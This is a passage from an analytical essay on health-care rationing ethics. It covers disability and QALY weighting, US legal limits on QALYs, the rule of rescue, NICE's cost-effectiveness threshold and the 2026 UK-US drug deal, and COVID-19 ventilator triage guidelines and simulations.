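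The new measures also affect how much a service can pay. Basu and colleagues calculate that a threshold of $50,000 per QALY corresponds to $34,000 per health year in total. Under the QALY threshold, a service would pay up to $768,000 for Cleo's treatment and $1.25 million for Ana's. Under the health-years-in-total threshold, it would pay up to about $870,000 for Cleo's and $850,000 for Ana's. Treatments that prolong healthy lives therefore have to be cheaper to qualify, and some patients who need them may lose access.

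*Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* compares three hypothetical treatments and finds that both measures can rank them inconsistently. It notes that the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, uses equal value of life-years gained. Some invented figures show how that measure can produce inconsistent rankings. Standard care gives patients ten years at a quality weight of 0.5, drug A gives them 20 years at 0.5, and drug B gives them 15 years at 0.9. Compared with standard care, A scores 10 for its ten added years and B scores 9 (five for the added years and 10 × 0.4 = 4 for better quality), so A ranks higher. But when A is compared directly with B, it adds five years and lowers quality by 0.4 for 15 years, which gives 5 − 6 = −1, so B ranks higher. The choice of drug therefore depends on which comparison the assessors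 make.

### Weighting a lifetime of disability

John and colleagues would keep the QALY but give extra weight to patients who have had worse lives. In their example, Cecile and Roberto are both 40, and each would live to 80 with treatment. Cecile is healthy, while Roberto has had a quality weight of 0.5 since birth. Treatment would raise her lifetime total from 40 QALYs to 80, and his from 20 to 40. They think a moderate prioritarian would probably treat Roberto.

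Roberto comes first only if the weights are steeper than the logarithmic ones used earlier. With those, the two benefits are equal, because both patients would double their lifetime total. If Roberto could live for only four more years, he would gain two QALYs compared with Cecile's 40, and John and colleagues would treat her.

Cleo's weighted benefit was 0.28 on the assumption that she had been healthy until now. If her quality weight has instead been 0.6 since birth, the same calculation gives 0.43, the same as for a healthy 45-year-old with her chance of survival and years to gain. Logarithmic weights thus remove the penalty for a lifelong disability without making the disability an advantage.

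They do not cancel it for someone recently disabled. If Roberto had been healthy until last month, he would go from 40 lifetime QALYs to 60, and his weighted benefit would be 0.41 against Cecile's 0.69. John and colleagues accept this as a consequence of looking at whole lives. But Harris's original victim was disabled in an accident, so the proposal protects her only if the accident happened long ago.

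### American law

In the United States, the objection gained legal force in August 1992, when the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused Oregon the federal permission it needed to use its ranked list. He cited the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which prohibits disability discrimination. Oregon had already abandoned its cost-per-QALY ranking, although *Bubbles under the wallpaper* describes the refusal as the defeat of an attempt to use QALYs. Federal officials objected mainly to the remaining influence of the public survey, in which people had rated conditions that most of them had never had. The officials thought such ratings reflected stereotypes about disability.

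The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* says more cautiously that the plan "arguably" disadvantaged people who were already disabled. It also reports the philosopher Dan Brock's view that the new law and Oregon's proposal together started the modern debate about disability and rationing. The federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993.

Congress later restricted the use of QALYs in particular programmes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a threshold of cost per QALY to decide what it covers, and bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using such a threshold. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, but forbids it in those negotiations to value extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people less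 than extending the lives of others. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban QALYs from all federal health programmes, but the Senate did not vote on it. A complete ban would also have ruled out the calculation that puts Karen ahead of Lisa.

In May 2024 the health department issued a broader rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The rule bars hospitals, insurers and state agencies funded by the department from denying or limiting treatment by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. A state Medicaid programme therefore could not use Cleo's weight of 0.6 to refuse her a life-saving drug. The rule does not prohibit cost-effectiveness analysis in general, and because this provision concerns extending life, it places fewer limits on measuring improvements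 in quality of life.

Texas and 16 other states challenged the rule in court in September 2024, mainly over gender dysphoria and the duty to provide care outside institutions. The department proposed an amendment in December 2025 that also concerned gender dysphoria. The ban on valuing longer life less for disabled people remained in the regulation at the start of 2026.

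## Visible patients and the patients who lose out unseen

A disabled patient whose insurer refuses her a drug because of her quality weight knows about the refusal and can sue. A patient who misses out on care because the money went to somebody else's drug cannot sue, since nobody can tell who that patient is. Many people would also spend far more to save a person they can see than to prevent the deaths of people they cannot identify.

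### The rule of rescue

The American ethicist Albert Jonsen called this pull the "rule of rescue" in his 1986 essay *Bentham in a Box*. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* reports that, while helping to assess new medical technologies, he noticed that decision-makers were willing to decide on grounds of efficiency whether to fund treatments that improve life, but not treatments that save it. "Our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*. He thought the impulse had great moral significance but could become a compulsion "more instinctive than rational".

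John McKie and Jeff Richardson point out in *The rule of rescue* (2003) that the rule involves both a preference for identified over statistical lives and a preference for saving lives over other kinds of treatment. Coby Howard, the Oregon boy who needed a transplant, was an identified patient. David Hadorn used the rule to explain the outcry when Oregon ranked tooth caps above surgery for appendicitis, but that outcry is evidence only of the preference for saving lives, because nobody knew who would get appendicitis.

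Rescues outside medicine show how strong the preference for identified people can be. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* cites the Chilean government's rescue of miners in 2010 and Australia's rescue of the yachtsman Tony Bullimore from the Southern Ocean in 1997. It then describes a hypothetical minister who would outrage the public by refusing such a rescue because each life-year would cost 20 per cent more than the health service normally pays and the money could extend more lives in hospitals.

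That reaction is a poor guide to running a hospital. Mining disasters are rare, so a government can pay for one rescue without worrying much about paying for the next. But a health service treats people in mortal danger every day, and money spent on one of them may be taken from the care of another who is just as ill.

Defenders of the rule can appeal to a duty that almost everyone accepts. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* quotes the philosopher Dan Brock's version, that people must save those in imminent danger if they can do so "at reasonable cost or risk". But a health service that rescues one patient has less to spend on others, whose health suffers, and Brock's wording leaves open how much of that harm is reasonable. A utilitarian might add that people feel safer in a society that never abandons anyone. That is a real benefit, but people would have better reason to feel safe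 in a society that prevented more deaths.

The main objection to favouring visible patients is that statistical victims will also be real people with names and families. Whether the public can identify a patient in advance often depends on luck, such as whether a newspaper prints her photograph. Egalitarians have as much reason as utilitarians to dislike a system that favours patients with good publicity.

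Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff (2015) proposed that officials use cost-effectiveness to decide how many intensive-care beds and helicopters to buy, and that doctors then do everything they can with those resources. This spares doctors from weighing cost against a patient's life during treatment, but it does not help officials who have declined to buy a drug and then meet a patient who needs it.

Countries differ on the rule of rescue. Australia's drug committee may take it into account when very few patients have the illness, the illness is severe, progressive and will kill them early, no alternative treatment exists, and the drug offers a worthwhile improvement. NICE declined to adopt the rule in 2008 because other people might lose care. Even so, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, up to ten times its ordinary rate.

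### Chances beforehand or final outcomes

A better argument for favouring identified people concerns how risk is distributed. Suppose £1 million can either free one trapped miner or buy equipment that cuts each of 1,000 other miners' risk of death from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The equipment would save three lives on average. But the trapped miner's chance of survival would rise from 0 to 100 per cent, while each of the others' would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

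Someone who adds up benefits buys the equipment, but someone who compares people's claims one at a time, as Scanlon does, must first decide how to measure a claim. On the *ex ante* view, a person's claim depends on how much a policy changes their chances beforehand, so the trapped miner's claim is by far the strongest. On the *ex post* view, it depends on how people end up, so three people who would otherwise die have claims as strong as his, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

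The philosopher Johann Frick defended the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed limb. A second would give each child a 0.1 per cent chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. About 1,000 children would die, yet the second vaccine seems better, and a parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably choose it. The *ex post* view has trouble explaining this judgement without adding up the children's claims, because a child's death is worse than any other child's paralysed limb.

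Frick then considers a third vaccine. It is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify, but it would protect everyone else completely. The expected result is the same as with the second vaccine, but these 1,000 children have no chance of being protected, so their parents have a strong complaint.

One objection to the *ex ante* view is that it would permit the survival lottery, which lowers almost everybody's risk of death. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage at which somebody has to act. An organ lottery fails this test because a surgeon must eventually kill one known person, who by then has nothing to gain. The second vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything further to the children for whom it fails.

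Critics ask why knowledge should make so much difference. If the second vaccine fails because of a gene that doctors have not yet discovered, the same children were always going to die. Yet discovering the gene would make an acceptable policy unacceptable, so officials would have a reason not to look for it. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a policy will harm someone, that person's complaint has its full strength even if we cannot identify them. Horton argued in 2017 that minimising the strongest individual complaint leads to implausible results on either view.

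Frick accepts that his view favours the trapped miner over a larger number of statistical lives. He sensibly treats this as one moral consideration among several, which a large enough number of statistical lives can outweigh. A health service therefore cannot use his theory alone to decide how much more to spend on an identified patient.

### What a £3 million drug displaces

Suppose a new drug gives 50 patients two QALYs each and costs the NHS £3 million more than their present care. That is £30,000 per QALY, which was the top of NICE's usual range until 2026. If the NHS elsewhere produces a QALY for £13,000, the same money would have produced about 231 QALYs there. The 50 patients gain 100 QALYs, other patients lose 231, and the population is 131 QALYs worse off. The drug would do more good than harm only if it added less than £1.3 million to the cost of the patients' care.

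The £13,000 estimate is contested, so the table also uses £6,000, near the bottom of the published range, and £15,000, which the Department of Health and Social Care uses to assess policies.

| Extra cost of the drug, which gains 100 QALYs | QALYs lost if one costs £6,000 elsewhere | If one costs £13,000 | If one costs £15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2.5 million | 417 | 192 | 167 |
| £3 million | 500 | 231 | 200 |
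| £3.5 million | 583 | 269 | 233 |

If a health service raises its limit, a manufacturer that would have sold the drug for £3 million may charge £3.5 million instead. The patients who receive the drug then gain nothing extra, and other patients lose another 38 QALYs on the middle estimate, as the last row shows.

Spread evenly over the roughly 58 million people in England, a loss of 231 QALYs is about two minutes of healthy life each. If nobody knows who will lose, then on the *ex ante* view in Frick's distinction, each person has a two-minute complaint against patients who gain two years. At ten times the price, the complaint would still be only about 20 minutes, so the drug would seem justified at almost any price. But the loss actually falls on a few people who each lose years, perhaps because they waited too long for a scan. A health service also makes many such decisions, so people have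 to judge the whole policy rather than each drug separately.

### How NICE got its threshold

According to NICE's manual, the highest acceptable cost per QALY should reflect the care that a new treatment displaces. But when NICE began work in 1999, nobody had measured this. The people who set up the system used their judgement to choose the range of £20,000 to £30,000, as Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) explain in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*.

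Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York published the estimate of about £13,000 in 2015. They compared how much different parts of England spent on groups of diseases with how many people died of them. Because areas with sicker people get more money, researchers in this field adjust for need and for the effect of illness on spending. They then convert the change in deaths into QALYs and add an estimate for quality of life. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues report that later studies using other methods and data also put the figure well below £20,000.

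Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. Patients gained about 3.75 million QALYs from these drugs, but the same money could have produced 5 million elsewhere in the NHS, so the net loss was 1.25 million. The researchers assumed that the NHS could produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, which implies extra spending of £75 billion, or £20,000 for each QALY gained from the drugs. If a QALY elsewhere actually cost £20,000 or more, the drugs caused no net loss. The 5 million QALYs forgone equal about a month of healthy life for each person in England.

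Drug companies thought the threshold was too low. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) complained of "twenty years of stagnation", which it said deterred investment and denied patients drugs available abroad. Some supporters of a rise argued that the threshold should at least have kept up with inflation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold is supposed to measure what the NHS can produce with its money, and that inflation is relevant only if the original figure measured this correctly. If £30,000 was originally too high, freezing it may have corrected part of the mistake.

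### The trade deal and the 2026 rise

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a deal with the United States under which British medicines and medical devices would enter the country tariff-free for three years. In return, Britain would spend more on new medicines and cut the main rebate rate for their manufacturers from about 23 to 14.5 per cent. In March 2026 ministers took the power to set NICE's threshold, and from April the threshold range rose to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY.

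NICE (2025) wrote in *Changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds confirmed* that the change was "designed to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies". The government did not argue that the NHS had become less productive. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that in a tax-funded service the government rightly decides how much to spend on health. This is a fair point about the size of the budget, but a threshold also determines how the NHS divides that budget between new drugs and everything else.

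Vallejo-Torres and colleagues warn that the change could make cost-effectiveness analysis "performative rather than informative". Analysts spend months estimating a drug's costs and benefits, and a committee then compares the result with a number that came from trade talks. NICE used to decide such matters by its own methods. It previously considered giving innovative drugs extra weight, but found no good moral or empirical case for doing so and rejected the idea.

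### The estimate of 229,000 deaths

In July 2026 *The BMJ* published an analysis estimating that the deal would cause 229,000 excess deaths in England by 2036. BMJ Group (2026) compared this with 137,000 during the COVID-19 pandemic up to June 2022. The paper, by Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, reaches the figure in four steps:

1. The deal commits Britain to raising its spending on new medicines from 0.3 per cent of national income to at least 0.6 per cent by 2036. The calculation assumes that the government meets this target and its interim ones, and that the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year.
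2. The extra cost to the NHS in England is then £1.3 billion in 2028 and £8.8 billion in 2036, or £44.7 billion in total.
3. If the NHS budget does not grow to match, this money comes out of other care.
4. Research on how death rates respond to NHS spending converts the lost care into deaths, mostly from cancer and from diseases of the heart, lungs and digestive system.

Including the effects on social care raises the total to 291,000. The paper also says that the NHS can prevent one death for £153,000. Dividing £44.7 billion by that amount gives about 292,000 deaths, which is close to the higher total. The headline figure implies about £195,000 per death, and an earlier estimate that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite, of 4,500 deaths for each £1 billion, implies about £222,000. So even economists who agree on the direction of the effect differ considerably on its size.

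The most detailed reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, points out that nobody will ever observe these deaths. The estimate assumes that the NHS would cut care of average value, but managers with years of warning might cut the least useful services first. It also leaves out the health that patients gain from the extra spending. Prices of new drugs often fall by more than 90 per cent when their patents expire, and the NHS can keep using the drugs at the lower price.

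Leaving out benefits is a serious fault in a figure for total harm, but how serious depends on what the money buys. NICE already recommends about 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, so Cross and colleagues expect most of the extra money to go on higher prices for drugs that the NHS would have bought anyway. Patients gain nothing from those higher prices, and they would have benefited from the later price cuts even without the extra money. But according to the reply, the 91 per cent leaves out drugs that companies never submit, or submit late, because they expect the NHS to pay too little.

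The reply also applies the same method to resident doctors' pay, which rose by 35.2 per cent over four years. The unfunded part of the rise will cost £15 billion to £18 billion by 2036, which the method converts into about 110,000 to 130,000 deaths once social care is included. This result is meant to look absurd, because without the rise more doctors might have gone on strike or left. It shows that a death toll means little when the calculation leaves out what would otherwise have happened. But it does not refute opportunity cost, since a consistent economist would agree that money spent on pay also can't be spent on other things.

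### What patients and the economy have gained

Ministers deny that patients will lose care. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said that the government would not cut NHS services to pay for it. He put the cost at around £1 billion, but the official forecast was £3.3 billion by 2028/29. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, the money will come from a £30 billion increase that the health department had already been promised. The economist Ed Wilson replied that new money has an opportunity cost too, because the NHS could use it to shorten waiting lists.

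Early figures suggest better access to new drugs. Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, found that the share of appraisals ending in a recommendation rose from 33 per cent in 2025 to 42.3 per cent in the three months after the change. The share that ended because the company submitted no evidence fell from 24.2 to 19.2 per cent. The ABPI said in *Access* (2026) that nine treatments approved in the same period would not otherwise have reached patients.

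NICE had expected only three to five extra approvals a year. But it had paused appraisals of borderline drugs until the higher threshold applied, so some of the nine were probably held over from before the change. The samples are also small, so the first three months are a poor guide to later years.

In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. This estimate doesn't show how much each patient would gain. If the deal costs £1.3 billion in 2028 and the NHS could otherwise produce a QALY for £13,000, the deal will displace 100,000 QALYs that year. To offset this, the 15,000 patients would have to gain an average of nearly seven QALYs each. Few new drugs provide that much, although the deal may also bring forward other drugs that the ABPI's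 estimate leaves out.

The economic case rests on investment and the national interest as well as patients' gains. In *Medicine* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed called the pharmaceutical industry and its medicines "critical to our national interest". ABPI's *Green shoots for UK pharma investment* (2026) reports £2 billion of new investment in Britain since September 2025. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million project in Cambridge that month, then announced £300 million of investment in April 2026, which it credited to the new pricing arrangement.

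Higher prices may also pay for research that helps future patients everywhere. Cross and colleagues doubt that British prices influence this research much, because Britain is a small part of the world market. Their critics answer that if every country reasoned this way, nobody would pay for research. That is a good reason for Britain to pay its share, but it doesn't establish what price Britain should pay. The protection from tariffs is also worth less now that a US Supreme Court ruling has cut the threatened rate from 100 to 10 per cent.

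### Why utilitarians and egalitarians can both object

Anyone who wants the NHS to produce as much health as possible can object that the US trade deal pays £35,000 for health that could be bought elsewhere for £13,000. A utilitarian in Bentham's sense must also count jobs, exports and future medicines, because they affect well-being too. These benefits might outweigh the lost health, but the government has not published the assessment that would let others check. When the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, requested it under freedom of information law, the government refused because publication might harm trade relations, according to *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement*.

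Egalitarians can object that poorer patients lose the most. Cross and colleagues cite research showing that cuts in NHS spending do more damage in deprived areas, where death rates are already high. Heart disease is strongly linked to deprivation, and generic drugs for the chronic illness it causes cost less than £20 a year. Help with stopping smoking costs at most £6,875 per QALY and often saves money. If the NHS provides less of these treatments to pay more for new drugs, it widens the health gap between rich and poor and lowers total health.

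Giving priority to the worse off does not justify the rise either. NICE already gives extra weight to severe illness, and the extra £5,000 per QALY also applies to drugs for mild conditions. For the most severe illnesses, the weight of 1.7 now lets NICE pay up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY, money that would provide 4.6 QALYs elsewhere at £13,000 each. Many of the people who lose that care have cancer or heart disease, so they may be badly off too.

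The rule of rescue also offers little support, because NICE decides for whole groups, including people who are not yet ill. Patients who stand to gain from a new drug can at least name their disease and campaign for the drug, while those who stand to lose seldom know that a decision about someone else's drug affects them.

Much of this depends on where the money comes from. If the government raised taxes on the well-off to pay for the drugs and left the rest of the NHS budget unchanged, an egalitarian would have far fewer objections, and the estimated displacement of other care would largely disappear. A utilitarian would still ask why the NHS should spend the new money on these drugs when it could produce more than twice as much health elsewhere.

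## Intensive-care triage in the COVID-19 pandemic

Doctors in a full intensive-care unit can see everyone they turn away, whereas nobody can name the patients who lose care when a health service buys an expensive drug. During the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020, more than ten people competed for each intensive-care bed in some parts of Italy, and doctors had to choose among them before anyone had written rules. Experts in many countries then hurriedly drafted guidelines.

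### What national guidelines recommended

*Systemising triage* compares 13 national guidelines and an early document from Italy's society of anaesthetists. Government committees wrote some, and medical organisations such as the British Medical Association (BMA) wrote others. The comparison leaves out the United States, where triage policies were local. In the table, a dash means that the comparison names no document.

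| Rule | Supported by | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Austria, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Switzerland | – |
| Save more life-years | BMA, Canada, Ireland, Pakistan, Italy's anaesthetists | – |
| Consider quality of life | Australia and New Zealand, Belgium, Sweden | Austria, Canada, Switzerland |
| Use age as a criterion or limit | BMA, Pakistan, Switzerland, Italy's anaesthetists | Austria, Germany, Ireland, Spain, Sweden, Italy's bioethics committee |
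| Fair innings | Australia and New Zealand, Canada, Pakistan | Belgium, Spain |
| Priority for health workers | Belgium, BMA, Canada, Ireland, Pakistan | – |
| Lottery | Canada | Switzerland |
| First come, first served | BMA, Spain | Canada, Pakistan, Switzerland |

Austria, Germany and Switzerland considered only whether a patient was likely to leave intensive care alive. Ben, with a 0.9 chance of survival, would therefore get the ventilator ahead of Ana and Cleo. Canada aimed to save both the most lives and the most years of life, which it called "a consensus value across expert reports". These aims conflict in the three-patient example, because saving the most lives favours Ben while saving the most years of life favours Cleo.

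Australia and New Zealand used the fair-innings argument only between patients with similar clinical priority. If doctors there judged Ben's 0.9 and Cleo's 0.8 to be similar, Cleo would come first because she is younger. Sweden put need first, giving priority to the most seriously ill and those with the poorest quality of life, provided treatment would help them. This can lead to more deaths when the sickest patients are also the least likely to survive.

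Philosophers have defended lotteries at length, but only Canada's guidelines allowed them, and only between patients with similar prospects. The BMA and Spain preferred first come, first served, although Canada pointed out that this penalises people who catch the virus later in the pandemic.

### Age limits in Italy and Switzerland

Italy's anaesthetists argued that an age limit for intensive care might become necessary, because frail elderly patients with other serious illnesses would probably need a bed for longer. The national bioethics committee rejected age as a criterion, along with any rule that excludes a predefined category of people.

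The anaesthetists' reason is how long patients need a bed, not how many years of life treatment would save. Suppose an older patient needs 20 days of ventilation and has a 50% chance of survival, while two younger patients each need 10 days and have an 80% chance. Treating the younger two one after the other saves 1.6 lives on average instead of 0.5. But this argument supports estimating how long each patient will need the bed, and age is only a rough guide to that.

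Only Switzerland set firm cut-offs, which combined age with the Clinical Frailty Scale. A score of 7 out of 9 on this scale means complete dependence on others for personal care. In a severe shortage, hospitals were to refuse intensive care to patients over 85 who scored 6 or more, and to patients over 65 who scored 7 or more. An early edition also excluded anyone expected to live less than 12 months, but a later edition omitted that rule.

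Fixed limits are quick to apply and leave little room for favouritism. However, a 66-year-old who has needed help with washing and dressing since birth could score 7 despite being no more likely to die of pneumonia. The BMA argued that such indirect discrimination would be lawful in a serious pandemic because it would be a proportionate way to save the most lives. That argument holds only if the criterion predicts who will survive.

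### Patients already on a ventilator

The BMA and the Australian and New Zealand guideline both stated that there is no ethically significant difference between refusing a ventilator and withdrawing one, a view that many people dispute. The Australian and New Zealand guideline allowed doctors to consider withdrawal once a patient's survival had become unlikely, whereas the BMA also allowed it for a stable patient whose prospects were significantly worse than a newcomer's. If Ana were on the ventilator with a 0.5 chance of survival when Ben arrived, she would probably keep it under the Australian and New Zealand guideline but might lose it to him under the BMA's guidance.

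### Four values and an objection

Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues proposed a framework based on four values in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020): maximising benefits, treating people equally, rewarding instrumental value and giving priority to the worst off. Emanuel and Persad had earlier helped devise the complete lives system.

In *Pandemic Justice*, Rhodes objects that these values are inconsistent. Maximising benefits means disregarding who receives them, which conflicts with giving priority to the worst off. Ben is the most likely to survive, but Ana is worse off if being worse off means dying younger.

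A framework can still include conflicting values if it ranks them, and Emanuel and colleagues called maximising benefits the most important value in a pandemic. But under a strict ranking, the other values, such as priority to the worst off, would matter only when expected benefits were equal or too close to distinguish, much as equality did for Sidgwick.

Rhodes also finds two incompatible reasons for putting health workers first. She accepts the argument that they can go back to saving other patients, but rejects the argument that they deserve a reward for the risks they have taken, because medicine is supposed to treat people without judging what they deserve.

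The guidelines support her concern that the two reasons lead to different policies. Canada's guideline gave health workers priority in recognition of the risk they took, even though it acknowledged that those sick enough to need a ventilator might not return to work in time to help. Pakistan's guideline extended priority to health workers' close relatives, and Canada's used participation in COVID-19 research as a tie-breaker. If hospitals reward past service, it is hard to explain why a bus driver who caught the virus at work should wait behind a hospital manager who did not.

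Rhodes's third complaint is that Emanuel and colleagues confuse maximising with triage. On her account, triage excludes the few patients least likely to survive and then treats everyone else by urgency, while a maximiser ranks every patient by expected benefit. She questions whether someone expected to live eleven months has a weaker claim to a ventilator than someone expected to live twelve.

She illustrates the difference with the American shortage of flu vaccine in 2004, when health departments gave priority to groups that included elderly people and those with weak immune systems. She says a policy of maximising life-years would have vaccinated the young and healthy instead. Her claim is wrong if older people face a much higher risk. Suppose the vaccine removes a one-in-500 risk of death from an 80-year-old with eight years to live, and a one-in-100,000 risk from a 20-year-old with 60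 years to live. Vaccinating the 80-year-old gains 0.016 life-years on average and vaccinating the 20-year-old gains 0.0006, so someone maximising life-years would vaccinate the 80-year-old first.

Her proposal is still a real alternative when patients are already critically ill. Ana, Ben and Cleo all have a reasonable chance of survival and are equally urgent, so her rules would not favor Ben. The number of lives hospitals lose by ignoring such differences depends on the patients they treat.

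### The Rochester simulation

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, tested several triage rules on the records of 3,707 hospital admissions around Rochester, New York. The patients were all adults who went on a ventilator between April 2020 and May 2021, and about a third had COVID-19. Ventilators were available at the time, and the researchers knew which patients had survived (72.6 per cent).

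The researchers simulated a shortage with one bed for every two patients. A computer paired the patients at random, gave each pair's bed to whoever ranked higher under a given rule, and repeated this 1,000 times. The researchers assumed that patients who got a bed lived or died as they had in reality, and that all the others died.

Several of the rules use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems for a total score of 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. New York's 2015 guideline sorts patients into three bands by this score. Maryland's protocol adds penalty points for an illness likely to kill the patient within a year, and Colorado's combines the score with chronic illness and age. The age rule gives priority to patients in younger ten-year age bands. Lotteries break ties.

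| Rule | Patients who survived | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36.3% | 0 |
| Maryland | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| New York (three SOFA bands) | 37.6% | 13.1 |
| Full SOFA score | 38.0% | 16.7 |
| Colorado | 38.9% | 26.3 |
| Age bands | 39.2% | 29.1 |

A lottery saves half of the 72.6 per cent because it fills half as many beds, and the patients in them are no likelier than average to survive. Age bands also saved about 3,400 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery, and New York's rule saved 416 more. The preprint that Herington and colleagues posted six months earlier gives almost the same results for these rules, with 28.7 lives and 3,408 life-years for age bands, and 13.2 lives and 416 life-years for New York's rule.

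New York's rule did poorly because it seldom distinguished between patients. About 86 per cent had scores in the top band, so in roughly three pairs out of four both patients fell into the same band and a lottery decided. This resembles what Rhodes recommends, and the rule saved 16 fewer lives per thousand than age bands. The choice of rule matters less in a mild shortage. In the preprint, with nine beds for every ten patients, age bands saved only 5.6 more lives per thousand than a lottery.

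### Why lives and life-years did not conflict

In Rochester, about 93 per cent of patients under 25 survived, compared with 76 per cent of those aged 55 to 64 and 50 per cent of those over 85. Younger patients were more likely to survive and also had more years ahead of them, so a rule that favoured them increased both the number of lives and the number of life-years saved. The conflict between these two aims looks sharp in the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo because the youngest of the three has the worst chance of survival.

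The aims of saving lives and saving life-years can support different choices between triage rules of similar quality, and certainly between two patients at the bedside. Herington and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the distinction makes no practical difference to a utilitarian choosing a pandemic policy. In the preprint, an earlier version of the Colorado rule saved fewer lives than the full SOFA score (14.7 against 16.7 per thousand) but more life-years (999 against 839).

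Even though the totals agree, the interests of younger and older patients conflict. The 29 extra survivors would each have to live another 117 years to account for all 3,400 extra life-years, so most of the gain must come from saving younger patients in place of older ones. A supporter of fair innings would welcome that exchange for its own sake. Someone who thinks every life has an equal claim would ask whether 29 more survivors per thousand justify giving an 80-year-old no chance against any patient from a younger age band.

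### What happened to racial groups

Earlier simulations had suggested that triage scores put Black patients at a disadvantage, but Rochester's results showed the opposite. Under the age rule, 60 per cent of Black patients and 65 per cent of Hispanic patients got a ventilator, compared with 47 per cent of white patients. New York's rule gave ventilators to about half of each group. Rochester's Black and Hispanic patients were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53 compared with 64 for white patients. Herington and colleagues doubt that age alone explains the difference, because white patients still had lower survival under several rules after adjustment for age. They suspect that it reflects which patients these hospitals treated.

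The preprint breaks down the lives saved per thousand patients in each group, again compared with a lottery:

| Rule | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 99.9 | 143.4 | 4.3 |
| New York | 16.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 |

Every group does better under either rule than under a lottery. Herington and colleagues describe choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality as a classic case of levelling down, since Black and Hispanic patients would lose a great deal and white patients would gain very little. It is not levelling down in Parfit's sense, because white patients do gain about nine lives per thousand. But it shows that a rule with more equal results can be much worse for groups that egalitarians usually want to protect.

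The same pattern may not hold at hospitals elsewhere, because the Rochester area has two large hospital systems and poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the other one. The researchers also estimated life expectancy from tables that differ by race, so the life-year totals partly reflect existing inequalities in lifespan.

### What the simulation left out

The assumption that everyone without a bed died probably overstates the number of deaths under every rule, since a few of them might have survived with other treatment. The lack of reassessment is a more serious limitation. Many American protocols give patients a trial of ventilation and let doctors reassign the ventilator if the patient does not improve. A rule that seems crude at admission might do much better if doctors could correct its mistakes a few days later, but researchers could not test this with the Rochester data.

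Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, model eight strategies for rationing ventilators, using daily records of 2,365 patients whom a New York City hospital system ventilated in the spring of 2020. Rationing begins when patients need more than 250 ventilators, and most of the strategies then rank patients again every morning. The researchers also vary how many patients die after being refused a ventilator, letting up to 30 per cent survive if they had survived in reality. They have run each strategy 10,000 times but will publish the results separately.

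### The German law and its annulment

Early in the pandemic, German doctors had only the recommendations of medical societies to guide them. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that nothing protected them from discrimination, and in December 2021 the court ordered lawmakers to provide that protection. According to the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, by an alliance of disability organisations, the court accepted short-term survival as a criterion. But it saw a risk that doctors would automatically associate disability with other illnesses or a poor chance of recovery.

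Göttert's *What is fair?* describes three principles in the German debate: a lottery, first come, first served, and the probability of survival. Parliament chose the probability of survival in December 2022. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, the law applied when an infectious disease had caused at least part of the shortage. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced intensive-care doctors normally had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. Once a patient had a ventilator, nobody could reallocate it.

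Under this law Ben would get the free ventilator. Cleo's quality weight of 0.6 could not count against her, which removes the form of double jeopardy that Harris found in QALYs. But a disability that had weakened her lungs could still lower her priority by reducing her chance of survival. Saving the most lives is easier to reconcile with equal respect for disabled people than maximising QALYs is, though it does not give everyone an equal chance of treatment.

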